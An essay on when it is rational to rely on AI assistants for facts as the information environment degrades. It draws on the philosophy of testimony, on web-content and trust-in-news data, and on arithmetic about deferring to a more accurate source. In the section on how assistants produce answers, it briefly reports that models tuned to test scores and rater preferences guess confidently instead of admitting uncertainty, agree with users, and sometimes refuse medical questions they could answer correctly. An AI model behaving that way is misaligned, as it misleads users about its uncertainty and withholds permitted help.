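# When it is rational to rely on AI assistants for facts as information environments degrade

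## Depending on others for facts, and what an AI assistant adds

An AI assistant is a conversational system that answers questions using a large language model, often after searching the web. People now ask assistants the factual questions they used to take to a search engine, a newspaper or a better-informed friend. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan et al., 2026) counts such systems among the primary tools for finding information. The information environment, meaning all the sources a person can realistically draw on and the cues for telling good ones from bad, has also become harder to judge. Whether it makes sense to rely on an assistant in those conditions depends partly on the technology and partly on when a person may believe something on another's word, which is an old question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge.

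A woman who takes blood-pressure tablets sees a post claiming that the manufacturer has recalled them. She asks an AI assistant whether the recall is real. Within seconds it replies that the recall is real but covers only certain batches, and that the batch number is on the bottom of the box. She believes this and goes to find the box.

Whether her belief is justified is a separate question from how the habit of asking an assistant affects her own judgment. Suppose the assistant is right about recalls 98 times in 100, and she has checked it often enough to know this. Her belief about the tablets is then justified. But after three years of asking, she may have forgotten that the drug regulator publishes recall notices, or how to tell a real notice from a forged one. Her neighbour, who avoids assistants, spends an evening comparing the post with the regulator's page, misreads a batch number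 and ends up with a false belief, but he also gets slightly better at judging recall notices. Philosophers have written far more about single beliefs than about such habits, and most of the concepts needed to answer both questions come from the work on single beliefs.

### Believing what one is told

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for any case of learning something by being told it, not only for statements in court. In Communications of the ACM, Robin Hill gives the examples of people who know their birthday because their parents told them, or know the way to a restaurant because a man on the corner told them. Whether a machine can testify in the full sense is disputed, but the text on the woman's screen serves the same purpose for her as the man's directions.

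The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* that testimony deserves belief only so far as experience supports it. He wrote that we trust witnesses because we have observed that people mostly tell the truth and that facts usually match their reports. He saw no other connection between a report and the thing reported. Our confidence should therefore depend on the record. A new report counts as proof if reports of its kind have always matched the facts, but it yields only a probability if the record is mixed. Testimony also needs to be stronger when the reported fact is more unusual.

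Philosophers who follow Hume on testimony are called reductionists, because they reduce its authority to that of perception, memory and inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they hold that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker if and only if the hearer has positive reasons, not ultimately based on testimony, to think the testimony reliable, and has no undefeated defeater. A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens the justification for a belief, such as evidence that the source is biased, and it is undefeated if no other reason defeats it in turn. Global reductionists require reasons to think testimony reliable in general, while local reductionists require only reasons to think this speaker reliable on this subject and this occasion.

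The philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued against the global version. To learn that people generally tell the truth, someone would have to check a great many reports, and most checks involve asking someone else, so the checking is either circular or endless. Nobody has time to personally confirm a fair sample of what historians and doctors say. The local version avoids this problem, since anyone can visit a friend and see the puppy he says he bought. But it has trouble with small children, who learn from their parents long before they can test their parents' reliability. It also has trouble with a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel and, it seems, reasonably believes the answer.

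Non-reductionists hold instead that a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless the hearer has an undefeated defeater, meaning an unanswered reason for doubt. Some add that the hearer must also watch for defeaters. The position goes back to Thomas Reid, a contemporary and critic of Hume. In a passage included in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he argued that nature gave people two matching principles, a tendency to speak the truth and a tendency to believe what others say. The first is strong even in liars, for "where they lie once, they speak truth a hundred times". As evidence for the second, Reid argued that if belief in testimony came from reasoning and experience, it would be weakest in infancy and grow with age, whereas children believe nearly everything and learn from experience to hold back. Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony* reports that Coady likewise treats testimony as an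 irreducible source of knowledge, in many respects on a par with perception and memory.

Critics object that non-reductionism permits gullibility. It lets a reader believe an anonymous post on an arbitrary website if they have no particular reason to doubt it, which many people find absurd. Jennifer Lackey asks us to imagine finding a notebook that aliens have dropped, written in what looks like English and reporting that tigers have eaten some of their friends. We know nothing about aliens, so we have no reason to doubt the report. Lackey defends a compromise in which the hearer needs some positive reason, enough to make relying on the speaker not irrational, and the speaker must in fact be reliable.

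Neither tradition fits assistants easily. Reid's presumption in favour of belief rests on the claim that human beings naturally tell the truth and that lying takes them effort. A language model has no such nature. If its output tends to be true, that is because of its training data, its later training and the documents it draws on. A non-reductionist who wants to extend the presumption to assistants needs a separate argument, and until someone supplies one, an assistant's output is uncomfortably similar to the alien notebook.

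Local reductionism looks more promising, since a regular user can build up a record of how often the assistant is right. But she needs a separate record for each subject. Elizabeth Fricker, a leading reductionist, objected to treating human testimony as one uniform category, because friends are excellent on their own taste in music and much worse on politics. An assistant's reliability may also vary by subject, though it answers questions about recipes, tax law and drug recalls in the same tone. A user can test the recipes by cooking them. If she checks a recall on the regulator's website, however, she is relying on more testimony, and a strict reductionist would ask why she believes the regulator. In practice, her reasons will mix things she has seen for herself with things she has taken on trust, and a sensible standard has to allow for that.

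Both camps agree about defeaters, which are reasons to doubt what someone says. This makes defeaters the most useful part of the debate for someone deciding whether to believe what they read on a phone. Hume listed several: witnesses contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak hesitantly or too vehemently. A hearer can use these reasons only if they are able to notice them.

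### Hardwig's argument for deferring

Hardwig (1985) begins *Epistemic Dependence* by noting how many things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer or that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but he could not do it for all of them. Epistemic dependence, in this sense, is believing something because another source has the evidence for it, without having that evidence oneself.

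Hardwig imagines a person A who has evidence that a proposition, *p*, is true. Person B has no such evidence, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. Hardwig argues that B then has good reasons to believe *p* too. B's information is about A, who has carried out the inquiry needed to find out whether *p* is true.

Hardwig thought this a very odd kind of reason because, in his view, it is no evidence for *p* at all. The case for *p* gets no stronger when B finds out about A's evidence. And a chain of people who each rely on the next must end with somebody who has looked into the matter, or the whole chain is worthless. The first point is open to objection, because if A is usually right, learning that A believes *p* surely raises the probability of *p* for B. Hardwig anticipated this objection and replied that most of his argument would still hold as long as we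 accept that B's reasons depend on A's, which is hard to deny.

B may depend on A without having done the inquiry, being competent to do it, or having the talent ever to become competent. B may also be unable to judge A's evidence, or even to understand it. Hardwig, who said he struggled with freshman calculus, was in this last position with relativity. He held that B's belief can still be rational. Otherwise, he argued, people's beliefs would paradoxically become less rational as their society learned more, because each person would lack a larger share of the relevant evidence.

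Hardwig then made the stronger claim that it is irrational for a layperson to insist on reading up on every question and deciding for himself. Kant had made thinking for oneself a basic rule for avoiding error, but Hardwig called this ideal romantic. He argued that someone who pursued independence across the board would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational beliefs". In his view, a patient should not diagnose himself, even after reading a little about his symptoms. The patient may raise objections, but he has to let the expert judge them, since only the expert can tell whether they are good. It is sensible for him to ask other doctors about his doctor, but this only lengthens the chain of dependence, because he then has reasons to believe that they have reasons to believe that his doctor has reasons for the diagnosis.

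Hardwig allowed that a layperson may rationally refuse to defer after finding that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the argument directly and will soon detect a colleague's bias. When experts disagree, the layperson should suspend belief or admit that their choice of side has no rational basis. Rational deference is impossible when nobody can say who the experts are.

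Experts also depend on others for facts. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the groups that analysed it measured 300,000 events to isolate 47. Many of the authors could not have explained how a given number in the paper came about. If the result counts as knowledge, then either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or it is the group that knows.

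This carries over only partly to the woman with the tablets. Marchal and colleagues cite Hardwig for the general point that nobody can master every subject, and they expect AI agents increasingly to mediate what people learn from experts and from one another. But Hardwig's experts are experts because of sustained and systematic inquiry, which the people who tested the tablets have done and an assistant that looks up a recall has not. The assistant fits better in C's place, in the middle of the chain, where what matters is whether its answer faithfully reflects what the people at the end found.

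B also needs good reasons to believe in A, and acquiring them takes some skill, such as knowing whom to ask, spotting the obvious quack and noticing who stands to gain. Alvin Goldman later took up the problem of how a novice could choose between rival experts. If asking an assistant about everything wears down that skill, the user also becomes less able to tell when deference is rational. So even someone who fully accepts Hardwig's answer to the question about belief still has to answer the question about habit.

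### Reliance, trust and reliability

People use "trust" for almost any kind of dependence, but philosophers mostly use it more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, the moral philosopher Annette Baier observed that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance, such as on an alarm clock, can only be disappointed. Relying on something means planning on the supposition that it will happen, which people can do even when they have doubts. Philosophers usually take trust to be reliance plus some extra factor, perhaps an expectation of goodwill, but they disagree about what that factor is.

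An essay in The Conversation applies the distinction to ChatGPT. A person who tells a friend that it is raining takes responsibility for that being true, and a friend who later learns that this was a guess may feel let down even if the guess was right. The essay argues that ChatGPT cannot take such responsibility, so people may sometimes be justified in relying on its output but should not trust it. Accepting this argument changes very little for the woman with the tablets, because she needs to know whether she may plan on the answer being true, which is a question about reliance.

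A source's reliability is the share of its answers to a given kind of question that are true, whether or not anyone knows that share. This differs from justification, which belongs to the person who believes the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on testimony illustrates the difference with two traffic reports. Rebecca, a reliable speaker, reports that traffic on one highway is bad, and Umar, an unreliable one, reports that another highway is clear. The listener doesn't know that one speaker is more reliable than the other. Philosophers called reliabilists hold that justification depends on how reliably a belief was formed, and on some versions of their view the listener is justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar. Critics find this hard to accept because the listener is aware of no reason to trust one speaker over the other.

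The problem of Rebecca and Umar becomes practical when a user faces two AI assistants that write equally fluent prose. Unless reliabilism is right, an assistant's high score on an accuracy test does not by itself justify a user who has never heard of the test in believing its answers. A user who knows that an assistant has a long and good record may be justified in believing an answer that happens to be false. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI (2026)* treats accuracy as necessary for warranted reliance and adds that the people who depend on an output must be able to evaluate it in context. This second condition is demanding because people use assistants mainly to avoid that kind of work.

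### How an assistant produces an answer

A user can reasonably infer different things from an answer depending on where it came from. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, come to store a great deal of information about the world, but they don't store each fact separately with its source. An answer drawn from the parameters reflects patterns across many documents, and Hill suggests that this is informative in itself, as a sign of what many people say on a subject. Such an answer is no help with a recall announced last week, after the training data ended.

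In retrieval, an AI assistant searches for documents and bases its answer on them. This brings in recent facts and can supply links for the user to open, but it also makes the answer depend on which pages the search finds and whether the model reports them correctly. Many answers mix retrieved text with patterns the model learned in training, and a reader often cannot tell which sentence came from which.

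Some false answers are to be expected from the way models learn. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace them to ordinary statistical error. Where nothing in the training data separates a true statement from a plausible false one, a model will sometimes produce the false one. They argue that these errors persist because of how developers grade models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model tuned to score well will guess. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above one half. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how established tests are scored.

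Later training also shapes tone, because developers adjust a pretrained model by rewarding the kinds of responses that human raters prefer. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale (2025)*, so a plausible invention can earn more reward than an admission of ignorance. They also tend to like answers that agree with them, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS) (2026)* lists among the causes of false output. But the same paper cites evidence that larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty and are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning their confidence roughly matches their accuracy. A model may therefore contain useful information about its uncertainty even when the wording of its answer does not convey it.

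This weakens one of Hume's cues. Hesitation in a human witness is some evidence of doubt, because most people find it hard to sound sure of what they are making up. An assistant may sound sure mostly because raters liked that tone. Refusals are similarly hard to interpret. An assistant may decline a question about a drug dose that it would have answered correctly, because its developer was cautious about medical advice and trained it to decline such questions. The woman with the tablets can infer little about the evidence from a refusal or a confident reply alone. She can learn more from a link to the regulator's notice, provided she opens it and can recognise a genuine notice.

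## How the information environment has degraded, and why people turn away from news

Whether the woman with the tablets can recognise a genuine recall notice depends partly on her and partly on what else is online. If nobody forges recall notices, she needs very little skill. People who call the information environment degraded may mean that it holds more false or machine-made material, that the cues for spotting such material have weakened, or that people have lost trust in sources that are still reliable. One of these changes can happen without the others. Forgers might post thousands of fake notices so clumsy that nobody believes them. She might also stop believing the regulator because she has heard so much about fakes, even if there are no fake notices. There is strong evidence that machine-made text has increased and that trust in news generally has fallen, but much weaker evidence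 that falsehood has increased.

### Machine-made text and false text

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that by August 2026 about 24 per cent of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. They used two AI detectors, programs that estimate from a text's wording whether a language model wrote it. They corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone was publishing AI-written text.

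*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) used the same archive as Visokay and colleagues and one of the same detectors, but found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues' figure for English-only pages is 33 per cent. The Pew team did not correct for the detector's errors, but a gap this large probably also reflects where each team drew the line between human and AI text. Counts of new material are higher than counts of everything online. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in over a third of the pages that had appeared since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the firm Graphite puts the share at about half of new English-language articles, roughly where it has been since early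 2025.

Most AI-generated text on the web is on sites that few people visit. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. The two least-linked groups, made up of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, accounted for 79 per cent of the increase in AI-generated text. The share of text that was AI-generated was about 12 per cent among the few hundred most central sites and about 6 per cent on .gov and .edu addresses, compared with 30 per cent on .com. TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds* reports that most of the AI-generated articles in Graphite's sample did not appear in Google results or ChatGPT's answers. The share of AI-generated text on the web is therefore a poor measure of its share in what people read.

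*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence that false claims became more common online as AI text spread. The researchers drew monthly samples of new websites from the Internet Archive for August 2022 to May 2025, by which time about 35 per cent were AI-generated or AI-assisted. A language model picked out up to five checkable claims from each site, and 50 online workers looked for evidence for or against them. Across months, the correlation between AI text and false claims was slightly negative and well within what chance would produce. Most US adults in the team's survey nevertheless believed they were meeting more falsehoods as AI text spread.

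This is the most direct evidence available on the question, but it is limited. Each worker checked claims from five articles, so the test covers at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight a month. A modest rise in errors could easily go unnoticed in a sample that small. Dolezal and colleagues did find that in AI-heavy months, more websites resembled one another in content and more were cheerful. That similarity could mislead someone who treats agreeing pages as independent evidence, even if the pages are no less accurate than before.

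### Cues that no longer help

A reader who cannot check a claim often judges it by its presentation, and generative AI has made good presentation easy to produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people talked by text with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five minutes and mistook it for a human 77 per cent of the time. In another study, people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80 per cent of cases. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models are unlikely to be easier to spot.

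How well people identify AI-generated content varies greatly with the task. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes accuracy figures as low as 28 per cent and as high as 85 per cent. Guessing at random between "human" and "AI" would be right half the time, so at the low end people were being misled by whatever cues they used.

These experiments test whether people can tell who made something, which matters less to the woman with the tablets than whether it is true. A regulator may use AI to draft an accurate notice. The participants also usually didn't know the source of what they were judging, and the source is the cue that would help her most. If she types in the regulator's address herself, she can avoid a forged notice however well it is written. But if she sees a screenshot of the notice in a group chat, she can judge it only by its appearance, which is a less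 reliable guide than it used to be.

Weak cues also harm honest sources. In October 2026, days after the award, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review because a journalist had reported that a detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. Visokay and colleagues, who describe the case, note that the author denies using AI and that the matter is unsettled. A reader who suspects everything that sounds machine-made will reject some true and honest work.

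### What the fall in trust measures

The main evidence on trust is the Digital News Report, a yearly survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. The 2026 edition surveyed almost 100,000 people online in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that 37 per cent of respondents trust most news most of the time, the lowest figure since the series began in 2015, after three years at 40 per cent. Trust fell significantly in 29 markets. In the United States it is 25 per cent overall and 15 per cent among people on the political right. The share of respondents concerned about what is real and fake online rose four points to 62 per cent.

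Trust in the best-known individual news brands has held up better than trust in news overall, which the institute attributes partly to people getting more of their news from sources they trust less. Suppose a man trusts half of the news he reads on newspapers' own sites and a fifth of what he sees on social media. If he gets 80 per cent of his news from the newspapers and the rest from social media, he trusts 44 per cent of it overall. If the newspapers' share falls to 60 per cent, he trusts only 38 per cent, even though his trust in each source has not changed. For the first time, more people now get news from social media and video networks (54 per cent) than from news organisations' own sites and apps (51 per cent), and only 22 per cent trust the news they see on social media.

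This cannot be the full explanation. In the Reuters Institute's podcast *Digital News Report 2026. Episode 1* (2026), the report's co-author Richard Fletcher says that trust in news also tracks trust in politics, and that separating the causes would take special kinds of data. But to the extent that the arithmetic is right, the headline figure overstates how far people have stopped believing reliable sources. The survey also measures trust but not reliability. In a country where the government has taken over the newsrooms, falling trust would mean that people had noticed the news becoming less reliable.

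AI assistants have made modest gains as a news source over the same period. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 per cent in a year. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that only 1 per cent of people call AI their main source of news, and that use is highest among those who already follow news most closely. Trust in news from AI chatbots is 20 per cent overall, 44 per cent among users and 17 per cent among everyone else. Experience may reassure users, or people who already trusted the technology may have been the ones who took it up. The survey doesn't show which, and neither explanation would show that the trust is deserved. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to assess whether a source is reliable, so some people already rely on AI to judge sources as well as to find facts.

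### Who avoids the news, and when that makes sense

In 2026, 42 per cent of respondents said they sometimes or often avoid the news, the same as the year before but up from 29 per cent in 2017. The figure was above 60 per cent in Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Turkey. Some of the largest increases were in Denmark and Norway, where the Reuters Institute suspects the crisis over Greenland had worn people out, along with two royal scandals in Norway.

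The Danish media researchers Morten Skovsgaard and Kim Andersen divide news avoidance into intentional and unintentional kinds. Intentional avoiders turn away because they find the news too negative, don't trust it, or feel there is too much of it. Unintentional avoiders have nothing against news but prefer other things, and they seldom come across it on a phone full of alternatives. In its survey, the institute asks people whether they are "actively trying to avoid news", which picks up only intentional avoidance. Unintentional avoidance probably shows up in other figures. The share of people very or extremely interested in news fell from 59 to 46 per cent between 2021 and 2026, and the share who follow it only casually rose from 16 to 25 per cent.

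Most people who sometimes avoid the news still see plenty of it, but a much smaller group hardly ever sees any. *Avoiding the News*, by Benjamin Toff, Ruth Palmer and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, draws on interviews with people in this group in Britain, Spain and the United States. These consistent avoiders are disproportionately young, female and from lower social classes. Many said news made them anxious and gave them nothing they could use. Habit and company also mattered, since people find news easier to follow when those around them follow and discuss it. Some of the women were caring for children or relatives and felt they had no attention or emotional energy left for news.

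For someone in that position, avoiding the news can be reasonable. A nurse who has read about the same distant war every night for a month loses little by stopping if another article won't change how she votes or donates. She would lose more by ignoring recall notices for medicine she takes. Avoiding the news for this reason also doesn't change how much she trusts her sources. She may still think her newspaper is perfectly accurate and return to it before an election.

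Distrust, by contrast, affects how a person judges the news she does see. Hume and Hardwig both accepted that a source's interest in the outcome is a reason for doubt, and many people think they see such interests in the news. GIJN's *‘Unsettled Time’* (2026), from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, reports that 70 per cent of people across 26 countries thought media owners had undue influence over the news, and the same share thought politicians did. The survey question, however, was only about how influential these groups are, so the figures may also include influence that isn't undue, such as an owner paying for investigative reporters.

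Whether such distrust is reasonable depends largely on whether it is selective. Discernment is the ability to tell true claims from false ones, measured by accuracy on both kinds. Someone who disbelieves everything never falls for a forged recall notice, but also disbelieves the genuine ones, and so has no discernment. If a newspaper has been too lenient toward its owner's businesses before, it is sensible to doubt its coverage of them, but not to extend that doubt to its football results or to every other newspaper.

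### How a bad environment might destroy knowledge

Blake-Turner (2020), in *Fake news, relevant alternatives, and the degradation of our epistemic environment*, argues that a person in a degraded environment may know less than she did before, even if she never believes anything false. He starts from the theory that a person knows something if and only if she can rule out all the relevant alternatives to it. If the only suspects are the butler, the valet and the gardener, and the evidence rules out the last two, then a detective can know that the butler did it. But suppose somebody mentions that the butler has a twin. The witness who saw the butler could not have told them apart, so the detective no longer knows that the butler did it, although the evidence against him is the same as before.

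Blake-Turner holds that drawing someone's attention to an alternative is enough to make it relevant, and that fake news does this constantly. In 2016 the American football quarterback Colin Kaepernick knelt during the national anthem to protest against police violence. Most people agreed that he was the first quarterback to kneel in protest, and on Blake-Turner's view they could know this from what others told them. In 2018 a post claimed that another quarterback, Tim Tebow, had knelt in 2012 to protest against abortion. Even a reader who doesn't believe the post has to rule it out to go on knowing that Kaepernick was first, and she may be unable to do so just because she has no reason to believe it. We have no reason to believe that the number of stars is even, for example, but we can't rule it out. Even if she can rule out Tebow, the post may make her wonder whether some other player knelt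 before Kaepernick.

One objection is that this makes knowledge too easy to lose. If someone at a bus station overhears a stranger claim that Barack Obama was born in Argentina, surely she still knows that he was born in the United States. Blake-Turner replies that most people can rule the claim out because they know how thoroughly journalists and opponents looked into Obama's birthplace. He thinks that someone without this background would no longer know where Obama was born.

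Blake-Turner's argument depends on whether merely hearing of an alternative makes it relevant. Many philosophers would say that it must also be a realistic possibility, given the facts, and on that view an isolated silly post does no damage. Blake-Turner himself suggests that far-fetched alternatives stop being relevant once people stop thinking about them, and admits that philosophers have little to say about how this happens. His argument is more persuasive where the alternatives are likely. If half the recall notices in circulation are forged, the possibility that a given notice is forged is relevant on anybody's account, and a woman who cannot rule it out does not know that her tablets are affected, even if they are.

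Blake-Turner also says that repeated exposure to fake news may harm whole communities by making people less confident in testimony generally and slower to believe it. He knows of only anecdotal evidence for this. If this does happen, true reports pass less easily from one person to another, so the environment gets worse even when everyone's caution is rational. Someone in a town full of liars, for example, is right to suspend judgment but still ends up knowing very little.

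Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings keep testimony honest. Sometimes they correct it directly, as when a tape showed, after months of denials, that Richard Nixon had ordered the CIA to obstruct the Watergate inquiry. More often their effect is indirect, because people describe an event more carefully when they know someone may have recorded it. Rini fears that deepfakes, which are recordings fabricated with machine learning, will weaken both effects.

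Don Fallis explains the loss in terms of information. A video is evidence of an event to the extent that it is more likely to exist if the event happened than if it didn't. Suppose that when a minister takes a bribe, a video of it appears half the time, and that when he doesn't, a fake appears one time in a thousand. The video then multiplies the odds that he took the bribe by 500, so a viewer who initially thought there was a 1 per cent chance that he did should now think the chance is about 83 per cent. If fakes instead appear one time in ten, the video multiplies the odds by only 5, and she should put the chance at about 5 per cent. Even a genuine video is therefore weaker evidence when fakes are common.

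Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, challenges both of them, arguing that deepfake technology is not especially well suited to producing believable political misinformation. Fallis's reasoning also depends on viewers having only the video. If they can learn who filmed it and which newspaper checked it, fakes without that history do much less to lower the video's value as evidence, though viewers then have to trust the newspaper.

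Neil Levy uses "epistemic pollution" to mean the corruption of the cues laypeople use to recognise experts. Examples include journals that publish anything for a fee and institutes with scientific-sounding names that exist to promote an industry's case. Hardwig thought that laypeople should defer to experts, but in a polluted environment a layperson can do exactly as he recommended and end up following a fraud. Levy thinks the fault then lies mostly with the environment, and that telling the layperson to think harder will not help much.

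### Whether the alarm is justified

Alberto Acerbi, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier think people worry too much about misinformation. They argue that it is a very small part of what most people see, so getting people to accept more reliable news would do more good than getting them to reject more false news. They base this on a simulation, but a simple example shows the reasoning. Suppose a reader sees 95 true reports and 5 false ones, and believes 60 per cent of the true ones and 30 per cent of the false ones. On average, she ends up with 57 true beliefs and 1.5 false ones. Teaching her to spot every falsehood would prevent 1.5 false beliefs, while raising her acceptance of true reports from 60 to 62 per cent would add almost two true ones. If a campaign against fake news made her slightly more suspicious of everything, she could easily lose more true beliefs than the false ones it prevented.

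David Coady (2019) makes a more political complaint in *The Trouble With 'Fake News'*. He compares the label "fake news" to "heresy", since both are used to narrow the range of acceptable opinion, and calls the alarm an "epistemic panic". He may be right about how powerful people have used the term, but we can't infer from that how many forged notices there are.

The arithmetic is sound within its limits, and it fits the finding that AI text gathers at the edges of the web. But it treats all beliefs as equally important, although one false belief about a drug can matter more than many true ones about football. It also uses an average, which doesn't describe the situation of someone whose feed is half false. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier published their argument in early 2022, before ChatGPT, so they could not account for how the cues have changed since. And if Blake-Turner is right, counting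 accepted falsehoods misses the harm that a false story does to people who reject it. Both sides still consider the loss of trust in accurate sources a serious harm.

When someone is deciding whether to ask an AI assistant, the overall state of the web matters less than how it affects each of her options. Suppose the woman with the tablets used to get the right answer about recalls 90 times in 100 when she searched for herself, and forgeries and weaker cues have cut this to 80. If an assistant is still right 95 times, she has more reason to use it than before. But an assistant that searches the web draws on many of the same pages, and may be no better than she is at telling a forged notice from a real one. If forgeries have lowered its accuracy to 75 times in 100, the same decline gives her a reason to go to the regulator's site herself.

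## The case for deferring to an assistant that knows better than you

Suppose the woman with the tablets has good reason to think that her assistant is right about recalls more often than she is. Before she asked it, she believed that the recall covered every batch, because the post looked genuine and a cousin had told her something similar. The assistant replies that the recall covers only some batches. She could weigh this answer against the post and what her cousin said, or she could put both aside and believe the assistant. Philosophers call the second option preemption, which means letting an authority's verdict replace one's own reasons on a question. There is a good argument for preemption, much of it arithmetic, though the idea may sound servile.

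### The track-record argument

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea of preemption to explain political authority. He held that an official normally has authority over a person if she would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following the official's directives than by working out for herself what to do. Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to belief. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she summarises her view that an authority's belief gives me a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces my other reasons rather than just adding to them. In her view, I am justified in treating someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth and avoid error by believing what they believe than by trying to work it out myself.

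It is not obvious why an authority's view should replace my reasons instead of just counting for more than they do. Zagzebski's answer relies on an example of Raz's, which Keren sets out and criticises in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*. A man has to decide whether to sell some shares. All he knows about a financial expert is that she gets such decisions right more often than he does. If he always follows her, he will make mistakes only as often as she does. If he gives his own judgment enough weight that it sometimes wins, he will err more often than she does, though less often than he would alone.

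Zagzebski asks for more than Hardwig did, because she asks people to set aside their own evidence, and Hardwig's layperson usually had none. She still thinks deferring is compatible with governing one's own mind. Her argument is that anyone who thinks for herself has to trust her own faculties, and if she uses them to conclude that somebody else is better placed to answer a question, it would be inconsistent to ignore that conclusion. Zagzebski wanted this argument to support traditional authorities, including the teaching authority of the Catholic Church, but it applies at least as easily to a source whose answers people can count and check.

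### Ninety per cent against seventy

Suppose that on yes/no questions of a certain kind the assistant is right 90 per cent of the time and the user 70 per cent. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the assistant is no more likely to be wrong on the questions she gets wrong. Out of 100 questions, the results will on average be these:

| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 63 | 27 |
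| Assistant wrong | 7 | 3 |

She and the assistant disagree on 34 questions, and the assistant is right on 27 of those, or about 79 per cent. If she always goes with the assistant, she gets 90 questions right. If she keeps her own answer in half of the disagreements, picked at random, she gets 80. If she does so in only one disagreement in five, she gets 86.

She will probably object that she wouldn't override the assistant at random, only when she was sure. This can work, but only on questions she gets right more than 90 per cent of the time. Suppose she is right 95 per cent of the time about a medicine she has taken for years. The probability that she is right and the assistant wrong is 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, and the probability of the reverse is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. When they disagree, she is therefore right about 68 per cent of the time and should stick to her answer. If she is right only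 85 per cent of the time overall, she is right in about 39 per cent of disagreements and should give way, even though she knows the subject well.

The possible gain from overriding the assistant is also small. Suppose her 70 per cent average comes from being right 94 per cent of the time on a quarter of the questions and 62 per cent of the time on the rest. If she could tell exactly which were which, and trusted herself only on the first quarter, she would get 91 questions right out of 100, one more than by always deferring. If she felt just as sure about a quarter of the questions but was right on only 80 per cent of them, she would average 87.5, so slight overconfidence would lose her 2.5 questions, more than the one she could gain through perfect self-knowledge.

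The assistant's 90 per cent accuracy is also an average. If it is right only 60 per cent of the time about shops in her town, she should rely on her own judgement there, which is right 70 per cent of the time. The argument therefore supports deciding subject by subject whether to defer. It doesn't show how accurate real assistants are, which has to be measured.

It also supports less than full preemption. A user who gave her own reasons the weight they deserve would still follow the assistant in every disagreement, but she would be about 95 per cent confident in the answer when she and the assistant agreed and 79 per cent confident when they didn't. A user who discarded her own reasons, as full preemption requires, would be 90 per cent confident every time. Both would get the same 90 out of 100 questions right, but the first user would have a better idea of which ten answers are likely to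 be wrong.

### Suspending judgment, and sources that are merely less bad

Keren accepts that people should often let an authority preempt their own reasons, but thinks the shares example fails to show it. The man with the shares has only two options, since putting off the decision has the same result as not selling. Someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgment, which is worse than believing the truth but better than believing something false. If she does so in some of the cases where she and the expert disagree, she can make fewer errors than the expert.

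In the example, a user who suspends judgment in all 34 disagreements ends up with 63 true beliefs and 3 false ones, compared with 90 and 10 if she always defers. She gives up 27 true beliefs to avoid 7 false ones, which is worthwhile only if a false belief is at least about four times as bad as a true belief is good. False beliefs are clearly not that bad in a pub quiz, but they may well be for the woman with the tablets, because wrongly believing that her batch is safe could hurt her, and if she suspends judgment she only has to call the pharmacist.

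Keren also objects that a source can be better than I am and still not good enough to believe. Ignorant Al knows that he is very likely to be wrong about some question, and that a student called Sue is slightly less likely to be. Suppose he would get 10 per cent of such questions right and she would get 15. Al improves his record by deferring to her, but he can hardly claim to know the answer just because his own guess would have been worse. Zagzebski concedes that her condition is not sufficient in such cases. Someone who asks an assistant to name a rare beetle from a vague description may be in Al's position, and should treat the answer as a guess even if it is the best one available.

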